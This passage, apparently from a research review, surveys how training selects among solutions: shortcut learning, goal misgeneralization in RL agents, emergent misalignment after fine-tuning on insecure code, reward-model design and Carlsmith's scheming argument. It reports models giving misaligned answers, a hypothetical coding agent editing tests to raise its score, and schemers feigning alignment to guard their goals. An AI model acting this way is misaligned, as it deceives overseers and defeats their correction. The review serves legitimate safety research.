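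Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, derived a result of this kind for networks whose output is approximately linear in the weights. They split the relation between features and labels into components of different strength and showed that strengthening one feature lowers the network's final response to another. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues do not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training. The derivation therefore establishes that features compete, but is weaker evidence that they do so through shrinking gradients, as the name "gradient starvation" suggests.

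If competition keeps a network from learning the photograph, changing the updates might let it learn the photograph from the same data. Yunis trained a four-layer network on the digit-photograph images until it converged, then found the three strongest input directions in each of its weight matrices. He restarted training with fresh weights and removed those directions from every update. Each further round blocked three more directions in each matrix.

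In the early rounds, swapping the digits for those of the other class made the network misclassify nearly every image, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. In the late rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 60 per cent of images. Training error was close to zero in every round, so the architecture could fit the same data with a rule that used the photograph, but ordinary training did not produce that rule.

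However, the blocking also removes directions that the network would need to recognise digits, so the late networks may have used the photograph because they could no longer use much else. Their error on ordinary test images also rose. Yunis also tried Muon, which strengthens the weaker directions of each update but leaves all of them available, and networks trained with it still ignored the photograph. But in the experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, Muon made networks rely more on a misleading pixel. Strengthening the weaker directions may not be enough to make a network use a second cue as complex as a photograph of a vehicle.

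### Use and representation

Randomising the photographs tests whether the network's output depends on them. Even if it doesn't, the network's internal activity may still represent the vehicle. Experimenters usually test for this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the vehicle from that activity.

Yunis trained a linear probe on the middle layers of groups of five networks. The probe distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1 per cent accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3 per cent for networks from late rounds. Both figures are above chance, so even networks that relied entirely on the digit carried some information about the photograph.

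This is weak evidence that they had learned to represent vehicles. Yunis notes that the figures are probably too high, because the probe had nearly as much capacity as the original network. A layer with random weights also passes on some information about its input, so a probe can score above chance on a network that has learned nothing about photographs. The 4.2-point gap between early and late rounds is about as large as the 3.9-point uncertainty he gives for the late rounds.

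Changing a network and watching its output is a more demanding test than a probe. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) did this with networks whose output had stopped responding to a feature. In a shallow ReLU network, restoring one saved bias raised the AUC for that feature from 0.50 to 0.95, so the network had kept almost all the information it needed. In a network with an additional trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the AUC only from 0.51 to 0.54. Restoring the feature's output weights as well raised it to 0.69, still below the 0.79 measured before the suppression. When a network's output stops responding to a feature, the feature may therefore be almost intact, or later layers may have partly lost it.

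The networks that Vasudeva and colleagues improved by retraining only the last layer are a clearer case of networks representing information they don't use. But the images with wrong digits could have taught the earlier layers about the photographs. When the digit is always right, the training data contain no such images to teach a network about vehicles.

### When the shortcut sometimes fails

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) measured how much the reliability of a shortcut matters. It added a shortcut to CIFAR-10 images, varied how strongly the shortcut correlated with the label, and tested the networks on clean images:

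| Correlation of shortcut with label | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2 |
| 0.8 | 74.8 |
| 0.95 | 58.5 |
| 1.0 | 10.2 |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. When the shortcut was perfect, the network learned nothing usable about the pictures themselves. At a correlation of 0.95 it learned a good deal about them, although the shortcut alone would have given it high training accuracy.

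Accuracy on clean images at that correlation also depended on weight decay, and was best at intermediate strengths among the seven tested. Networks with weaker decay kept relying on the shortcut, and those with stronger decay learned less overall. This comparison held the data and architecture fixed, but weight decay is an explicit penalty, so the effect is not an implicit bias of the optimiser.

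Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to explain the change from shortcuts to more complex features. They count a rule as simple if its description is short. Their ideal learner chooses the rule that minimises the length of this description plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels from the rule.

Suppose a shortcut is right 95 per cent of the time. Encoding its errors takes about 0.29 bits per example. If a rule without errors takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the shortcut gives the shorter total description up to about 3,500 examples, after which the exact rule does. If the shortcut is always right, the longer rule never gives a shorter total, however much data there is, which agrees with the last row of the table.

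On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks selected features in the same order as the ideal learner as the data grew. Marty and colleagues also identify cases where more data does not help, because the complex cue is unreliable and a smaller dataset keeps the network from learning it. Their account predicts the outcome from the data and a measure of complexity, without reference to the path of training.

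Researchers disagree about how to measure complexity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions based on the number of linear pieces, the frequency of the function, the number of parameters a model needs, the length of the shortest description, and how easily a probe can read the feature from an untrained network. These definitions often agree, but the architecture can change which features are easy to learn. Paren trained transformers and fully connected networks on parity features, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A longer bit string makes the subset harder to find. The transformers handled noisy features better than the fully connected networks did, but struggled to learn long ones, which the fully connected networks handled better.

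That comparison does not isolate the architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and were trained with a different learning rate and more regularisation. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) made a narrower change, replacing the fixed ReLU with a nonlinearity whose shape was learned during training. In the shortcut tasks it examined, networks with learned nonlinearities generalised better because they found more complex solutions, so part of the bias towards simple cues comes from the ReLU.

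### A hundred runs of one recipe

In the tests with perfect cues, nearly every run ended with the same rule. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a task where chance made a large difference. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

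All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new examples of the same kind as the training data. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs where counting shared words gives the wrong answer. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped in this way ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. A model that scored 0 judged that the first sentence implied the second in every such pair.

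The data, architecture, pretrained weights and optimiser were all the same, so this spread is path dependence in the sense used here. Ordinary test accuracy varied by only 1.2 points and so gave almost no sign of the spread. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that training is about equally likely to reach. Their design does not show whether the order of the examples or the classifier's starting weights mattered more.

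Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, connected such differences to the shape of the loss. They fine-tuned text classifiers on three tasks and measured the loss along straight lines between the weights of pairs of classifiers. Some pairs were separated by a large loss barrier, which was unexpected for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The models fell into clusters, with low loss along the lines within a cluster and barriers between clusters.

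On diagnostic sentences, models in one cluster acted as if word order did not matter, while those in another relied on rough cues from sentence structure. In these classifiers, the low-loss region a run entered correlated with the rule it learned, but the barrier may not be what keeps the rules apart. Two different rules can also share a low-loss region, as they do in the coin game's scoring program.

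### Moving the coin

An agent's actions affect which situations it trains on, so a preference for one goal can change the evidence it later receives. In the coin experiments, Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels that had the coin at a random place instead of at the right-hand end. As this share rose from zero, the agents missed a displaced coin less often, and a few per cent of levels was enough for a large improvement.

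The reward stayed the same and only the levels changed, so the experiment shows that data can remove the ambiguity without many examples. It does not explain why agents went right when the ambiguity remained, which is part of Levine's open problem about the one-dimensional coin game.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how rare the informative levels can be before the reward no longer rules out the proxy. In its example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". A level is called distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy gets a return on the true goal more than a fixed amount C below the best possible. Return is the total discounted reward, scaled between 0 and 1.

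Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose training can find any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy after deployment. Its true return there is more than βC below the best possible, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment. For example, suppose 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, ε = 0.02 and C = 0.9. The policy that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average in training, but more than 0.89 in deployment if 99 per cent of levels there are distinguishing.

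The theorem shows that such a policy is possible but not that training will find it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model inductive bias.

Their remedy replaces average return with regret, the gap between an agent's return on a level and the best return any policy could get there. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent is trained to minimize this worst-case regret. The agent can see the layout of the level, so some policy is optimal everywhere and has a worst-case regret of zero. The second theorem is that a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels in deployment. In the example above, the policy that ignores the cheese has a regret above 0.9 on a distinguishing level, so it cannot qualify.

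Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not give the same guarantee. The adversary could pick levels where even the best policy earns little, and the agent would learn nothing about the cheese from them. The guarantee for regret holds only if the adversary can produce distinguishing levels before deployment and the reward is correct on them. If the adversary is imperfect, the bound weakens in proportion.

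In randomly generated grid worlds, standard training on a fixed mixture of levels produced goal misgeneralization. Existing methods that adapt the levels to raise regret were more robust, but they did not always find a minimax policy. Some agents still pursued the proxy, though this happened less with the more advanced methods. Because these methods change which levels the agent sees, their success is evidence about the effect of the training data. It does not show which goal an agent would learn from levels that fit the intended goal and the proxy equally well.

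### Goals learned one after another

When training has several stages, a goal learned in an earlier stage may also survive after its reward is removed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that saw an 8 × 8 maze as an image. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. There were 12 possible goal objects, each combining a colour (red, blue or black) with a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring).

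They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for three million steps. They then made copies of each agent and trained each copy for another three million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, made up of the 96 two-stage agents this produced and the 12 single-stage agents. A larger set of 298 agents also includes agents trained with a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

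Each test maze contained two objects, and training on single goals had not determined which one an agent should choose. A new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Brown and Young ran every agent 100 times on each pair and recorded how often it reached one object first, the other first, or neither.

#### One score for every object

Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices were consistent. They could have been erratic, or cyclic, with the agent preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, like a chess rating. The predicted probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, through the logistic function. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the choices on the rest.

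Averaged over the larger set of agents, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs, excluding pairs where the agent chose the two objects almost equally often. A single ranking of objects therefore describes most of each agent's choices well. This supports the claim that the agents pursued goals, as defined by behaviour, but does not show that the networks represent the scores internally.

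Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross had the most influence. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, its value grew further, and the second goal's new feature gained much less value than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

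#### Predicting preferences from training history

Their method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a vector w of ten numbers, one for each feature. An object with features φ has the value v = φ·Sw, where the matrix S determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how learning about one affects the others. When no other object is present, the method predicts that the agent reaches its goal with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function.

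The method then simulates training by gradient ascent on this probability plus τ times its entropy, which is highest when the probability is one half. The entropy term stops the value from growing without limit, and the simulation settles where the goal's value is 1/τ. With no distractor, all movement is along one direction, Sᵀφ, so if a stage runs to convergence, the result is

w = w₀ + ((1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ.

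This is the point closest to w₀ at which the new goal has the required value. The same rule governs gradient descent on least squares, and here it applies once for each stage.

A simplified version, in which every feature is equally easy to learn and 1/τ is 1, reproduces the main findings. All the values start at zero:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
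| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Blue cross, then red ring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the first stage gives red and cross 0.5 each. The red ring starts the second stage at 0.5 because it is red, so that stage adds only 0.25 each to red and ring, and leaves cross at 0.5. The agent then values a red cross at 1.25 and a red ring at 1, so it prefers its old goal to its current one. In the last row, the goals share no feature, so ring gains the full 0.5 and the order of the stages would not matter.

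Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to the observed choices of the 298 agents, covering S, τ and the starting value. The fitted values also account for the difference between crosses and diamonds. Starting from zero, the formula assigns about 67 per cent of a red cross's value to its shape, compared with 44 per cent for a red diamond. Learning about one shape can also lower the value of another, most strongly between crosses and rings.

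To see which parts of the model mattered, they compared it with simpler versions. The measure is the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choice frequencies, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to single-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
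| The same, with no effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No model that adds up feature values could do better than 0.125 in the first column, even if fitted to each agent separately. The full model comes fairly close to this limit, and it predicted two-stage agents reasonably well from single-stage agents alone.

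Using only the last stage makes the predictions much worse, so an agent's earlier training affects what it pursues. Ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference when the model is fitted to all agents. This may be partly because order matters only for some pairs of goals. In the simplified version above, it matters when the two goals share exactly one feature, as they do for 40 of the 96 two-stage agents. What an agent has trained on therefore explains much more of the variation than the order of its training.

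Brown and Young varied the goals and their order but kept the architecture and learning algorithm fixed. Their results are evidence that the history of training data affects the final goal, but they didn't test the effect of the optimiser. They trained each agent with only one seed, so a difference between two agents could be due to chance, although patterns across many combinations of goals are less likely to be. The preference for shape probably comes from the convolutional network, since earlier work found the same preference in image classifiers.

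Whether early goals persist also depends on whether the old goal object appears in the second stage. Without distractors it never did, so the agent lost no reward by continuing to value it. Brown and Young add that much longer training might weaken both the early values and the advantage of prominent features. Developers also train chat models in stages, but with far more varied objectives than reaching one object in a maze. The assumption that an agent's values add up feature by feature may also fail for goals that can't be divided into features.

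## Language models: what fine-tuning experiments and deployed systems show

Fine-tuning usually covers a narrow range of prompts, and many different changes to a pretrained model would fit those prompts equally well but affect its other answers differently. Most earlier experiments started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that already has features and habits from pretraining. If fine-tuning tends to produce some of these changes rather than others, the reason may therefore be the starting model rather than the optimiser.

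### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025 and call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. On selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, such as recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50 per cent.

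Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters.

At least two rules fit the original data: "write insecure code" and "harm the user". This resembles the coin game, but Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the misconduct is diffuse and not directed at a goal. Emergent misalignment shows how a behaviour spreads to new prompts, but it is weaker evidence of a learned goal than the maze agents' consistent choices.

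They also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten steps during training to follow how the effect developed. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their preference for misaligned answers after about 40 steps. Their coding had begun to differ earlier and kept changing afterwards, so stopping training early would not simply fix the problem. The comparison varied the training data but not the optimiser, and used five random seeds for each dataset.

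### The narrow and the general solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data does not learn to misbehave only in that narrow domain. Ordinary fine-tuning leads to the general solution, in which the model also misbehaves outside that domain. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that they used a KL-divergence loss to find directions of fine-tuning that avoid broad misalignment. KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how much probabilities p differ from probabilities q. When such a term is applied to prompts outside the narrow domain, it penalises changes in the model's outputs there, so a narrow solution can have a lower total loss than a general one.

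They compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how low a loss a solution reaches for the size (norm) of its change to the parameters. Stability is how well it keeps that low loss when the parameters are perturbed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the general solution was much easier to achieve than the narrow one by these measures.

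The two measures can disagree. In the version of the coin game's scoring program with product weights and c = 3, pure "go right" has a squared norm of at least 2/3, compared with 2 for pure "go to the coin", so "go right" is the more efficient solution. But the flattest minimum is pure "go to the coin", which is more stable under small perturbations. An advantage on both measures is stronger evidence of a preference than an advantage on only one.

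This is the closest test in language models of whether training tends to reach one solution rather than another that fits the same narrow data. However, efficiency and stability are properties of the solutions and the loss around them, so measuring them does not isolate the optimiser's contribution. A solution that gradient descent reaches easily may be harder to reach with sign descent or Muon, because they give directions different weights.

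Pretraining could also explain the result. A small change can make a model misbehave in many domains if pretraining gave it features that harmful answers in those domains share. A model with different features might need a larger change to learn the general solution than to learn the narrow one.

The fine-tuning method also matters. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. This limits the available changes and could make some solutions harder to reach. The narrow solution also needed an extra loss term, so the comparison does not measure how often ordinary training would find it by chance. Separating the effects of the optimiser, pretrained model and fine-tuning method would require repeating the comparison with different choices of each.

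#### Changing the learning schedule

Zhang and colleagues tried to reach other solutions by varying the learning rate while fine-tuning a Qwen model with LoRA on risky financial advice. Their schedules lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it or cycled it up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment on other questions than the other run. Any such differences became small as they added test questions. In most cases, broad misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

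No schedule therefore meaningfully reduced misconduct without raising the loss. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce emergent misalignment. Changing a schedule is also a milder intervention than changing the update rule.

#### What the starting model and the data explain

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions or behave safely. The effect therefore does not require such training, but the result does not show how much pretraining contributes.

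In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before harmful fine-tuning to predict where misconduct would appear. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The original models' answers showed almost no such relation.

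They also rewrote training examples between an advice format and a code format without changing the content. The advice format caused more misalignment, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. In one model, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but nearly unrelated after training on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). The "general solution" may therefore be a different internal change for each kind of data.

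Some of the misconduct may also come from forgetting earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question site. Even the highest-voted answers led to broad misalignment, although the most down-voted ones led to more. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length explained much of this apparent recovery. After the experimenters equalised the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

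### Changing only the optimiser

Several 2026 experiments compare AdamW with Muon in fine-tuning. They measure performance and forgetting, so they test whether the optimiser changes the solution but provide only indirect evidence about what the model pursues.

In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found that Muon did worse than Adam at fine-tuning models pretrained with Adam. They link this to the optimisers' different implicit biases. Stronger updates disrupted pretrained knowledge more, and LoRA, which constrains the updates, narrowed the gap between the two optimisers.

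*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compared optimisers at equal fine-tuning loss. Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in a small GPT-2 model and 2.1 times as much in Pythia-70M. The paper attributes these differences to the fine-tuning optimiser alone.

The pretraining optimiser can have its own effect, however. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning forgets less when it uses the same optimiser as pretraining. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tested every pairing of AdamW and Muon for pretraining and fine-tuning, in models with 60 million parameters trained on school mathematics. AdamW was the better fine-tuning optimiser for models pretrained with AdamW, but the choice made little difference for those pretrained with Muon. With large pretraining budgets, the Muon-pretrained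 models forgot more under either fine-tuning optimiser, so the cause lay in the pretrained model.

Results from larger models give less reason to expect that a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers has a lasting effect. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found little evidence that switching optimisers harms final performance. Muon remained competitive for supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 14 billion parameters that had been pretrained with AdamW. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the two optimisers performed about equally well and both caused little forgetting, although they changed the parameters differently. Forgetting was more closely associated with how far the model's answers had moved from those of the starting model than with the choice of optimiser.

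Researchers could directly test the optimiser's role in emergent misalignment by fine-tuning copies of one model on the same insecure code, some with AdamW and others with Muon, and stopping at equal loss. They would repeat the runs with several seeds and compare the models' answers to unrelated questions. A difference between optimisers larger than the spread between seeds would show that the optimiser affects how misconduct generalises. Showing that it changes a model's aims would also require testing whether the model chooses consistently when the situation changes.

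### Reinforcement learning and the nearest solution

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate supplied answers. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on a robot task with a seven-billion-parameter model. The reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier abilities.

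To find the reason, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers fixed in advance, and in each pair only one method learned from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own answers reached the same performance as the others while moving the model less far from its starting point, so the source of the answers mattered more than whether the method learned from wrong ones.

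In a more controlled test, a small network had to label even handwritten digits with any even number and odd ones with any odd number, so many sets of answers were perfect. The KL divergence from the starting model on this task predicted how much the network forgot about a separate task involving pictures of clothes. A curve based on that divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71 per cent in the language models. When the experimenters supplied the correct labels that required the smallest divergence, the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from the answers it leads to, and supervised training can reproduce that advantage with suitable data.

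Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two right answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The always-correct policy closest to this starting policy in KL divergence gives B and C probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their ratio. Its divergence from the starting policy is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Supervised training on C alone also leads to perfect accuracy, but the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

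Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training reaches the closest perfect policy if the reward is binary, the available policies form a convex set and certain regularity conditions hold. They treat training as repeated projections, each of which reweights the current answers by reward and then finds the available policy that best matches the result. Small gradient steps can lead to a different policy. If each of the three answers has its own adjustable score, and a softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, gradient flow initially raises B's score three times as fast as C's. When accuracy reaches 99 per cent, B has a probability of about 0.95 and C about 0.04, so training has amplified the starting model's preference for B over C instead of just preserving it.

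If B followed a proxy and C followed the intended goal, both would earn full reward, and the starting model would influence which one dominated. Pretraining could influence a learned objective in this way, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured abilities and forgetting, not aims. They also note that the relation between divergence and forgetting has not been tested in the largest models.

### Stalling without a local minimum

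Reinforcement learning can also fail to change a model at all, even when a better policy exists and no local minimum blocks the path to it. Policy-gradient training compares the rewards of the model's own answers. If the rewards are all equal, the comparison gives no direction for changing the weights.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt has a length of at most

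6Lγσ^(2/3),

where L is the maximum answer length, γ measures how strongly the model's output scores respond to its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across its answers. The gradient therefore vanishes as σ approaches zero, whether the average reward is high or low.

With one rewarded answer of probability p and one unrewarded answer, σ² = p(1 − p). Let θ be the log-odds of the rewarded answer. Gradient flow on the expected reward changes θ at the rate p(1 − p), while supervised training on the rewarded answer changes it at the rate 1 − p. The time to reach p = 0.5 is then:

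| Starting probability | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | 14.8 |

For small p, reinforcement learning increases p at a rate of about p², the same law as for three small weights near a saddle. Here, though, the model is on a long, nearly flat slope with no critical point at any finite θ.

Razin and colleagues found many prompts with little variation in reward in three of seven datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5. Adam did not solve the problem, because these prompts still contributed little to each batch. A short supervised phase helped. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on one per cent of the prompts reached 96 per cent of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

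The problem takes an exact form in GRPO, a common method that generates a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. As *ExTra* (2026) shows, a group with identical rewards gives no reward-driven gradient, and only a separate penalty for leaving the starting model can then move the weights. If each answer is right with probability p, a group of g independent answers has identical rewards with probability

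pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ.

For p = 0.01 and g = 8, this is 92 per cent. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the penalty dominated training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts.

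The same stall can keep a model following a proxy. If some answers follow the intended goal and others follow a proxy, but all earn full reward, the reward doesn't push the model toward either kind. And if the model almost never produces the intended behaviour, training can rarely reward it.

### Two reward models from the same preferences

Developers often obtain the reward from a reward model, which is trained on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one that people or other models preferred. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow if the reward model gives the starting model's answers similar scores, even if it ranks them correctly. A more accurate reward model can therefore be less effective for training.

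Reward models that agree on the training pairs can also rank new answers differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs with the same data, loss and initial language model. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. An implicit one uses

β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

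where π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the initial model's, and β is a constant.

In one test, explicit and implicit models both learned to prefer four responses that expressed agreement to four that expressed disagreement. Both ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When the experimenters paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time.

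The designs can differ in a simple case where answers are single words, the internal representations stay fixed, and training compares "Yes" with "No". Training then changes only the implicit model's output weights for these two words. "Sure" and "Nope" start with equal rewards, and their log-probabilities change by the same amount, so their rewards stay equal. The explicit model can rank them correctly if its representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes" more than that of "No". Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-word answers, in which the explicit model approaches the maximum-margin direction found by Soudry and colleagues.

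They also tested language models with up to eight billion parameters without fixing the representations. Explicit reward models were more robust to paraphrases and translations, but implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code. The experiment isolates how the model computes its reward, which is part of the training set-up's inductive bias, but it does not vary the optimiser or establish path dependence. The difference could still affect what a language model later learns to pursue, because the reward model determines which answers training reinforces.

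### What deployed systems can reveal

Developers often fine-tune models on narrow tasks before deployment, so effects like emergent misalignment could appear in practice. Betley and colleagues caution that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model can cause in practical situations. Researchers can avoid this gap by observing a deployed system, but they usually have less control over the causes of what they observe.

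Suppose a coding agent changes a program's tests instead of fixing the fault. Several explanations would fit this behaviour. The agent may pursue a high test score, it may have misread its instructions, or it may have found the fault too hard and taken the only action that seemed available. Investigators could rerun it with tests it cannot edit, with an easy fault, or with a second way to raise the score without fixing the program. If it repeatedly finds new ways to raise the score while neglecting easy repairs, "raise the score" predicts its behaviour better than "fix the program".

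This would be good evidence about the learned objective as defined by behaviour. Investigators would also need to vary the system prompt and the tools, because these can produce the behaviour without a change to the model's weights. The agent's written explanation could suggest further tests, but it is another output of the model and does not by itself show what caused the action.

Even strong evidence of what a model aims to do does not show why training produced that aim. The training reward may have favoured editing tests, in which case almost any successful optimiser could have produced the same behaviour. Pretraining may have made the behaviour likely from the start, or the optimiser may have selected it from several policies that earned equal reward. Investigators cannot distinguish these explanations by studying a single deployed model, because all three predict the observed behaviour.

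Chance is another possible explanation, since the 100 BERT models differed widely despite sharing a training recipe. If a recipe produced the aim in only one run in five, the probability that ten new runs with different seeds would all produce it would be about one in ten million. Ten such results would rule out that degree of luck but, as with the coin agents, would not show whether the data or the optimiser was responsible. To find out, developers would have to change the optimiser while keeping the data, starting model and final performance as constant as possible.

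Repeating the full training of a large model is expensive. Developers could instead start new runs from a saved checkpoint, though this would test only the influence of training after that checkpoint. They could also repeat the full process with smaller models, but a negative result might not carry over to larger ones, since emergent misalignment was nearly absent in the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested.

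## Arguments about which goals training would select in future systems

Moving the coin exposed the agent's proxy because the agent had no reason to hide it. A more capable system might have a reason if it understood that it was in training and had aims its developers would want to remove. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls such a system a schemer if it seeks high reward in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. During training, a schemer can behave exactly like a system that wants what its developers want, so arguments about whether to expect schemers rely largely on theories of how training selects among solutions that score equally well.

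These theories leave room for wide disagreement about how likely scheming is. Carlsmith's gut estimate is about 25 per cent for a model trained on long, varied real-world tasks with the standard methods of 2023. He assumes the model is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) puts the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

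### What scheming requires

Carlsmith lists three conditions. The system must have situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model in training and what training rewards. It must care about something beyond the episode, which he defines as the period over which the gradients push the model to get results. And it must expect that earning reward now will help it, or other AI systems, gain power that serves this goal.

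The usual reason for that expectation is goal-guarding, in which the system earns high reward so that training won't change its goal. This may not work, because training keeps adjusting the weights after the system adopts this strategy, and the adjustments may change its goal too. Once any long-term goal leads to the same behaviour, the reward also no longer favours one such goal over another, so regularisation could change the system's goal.

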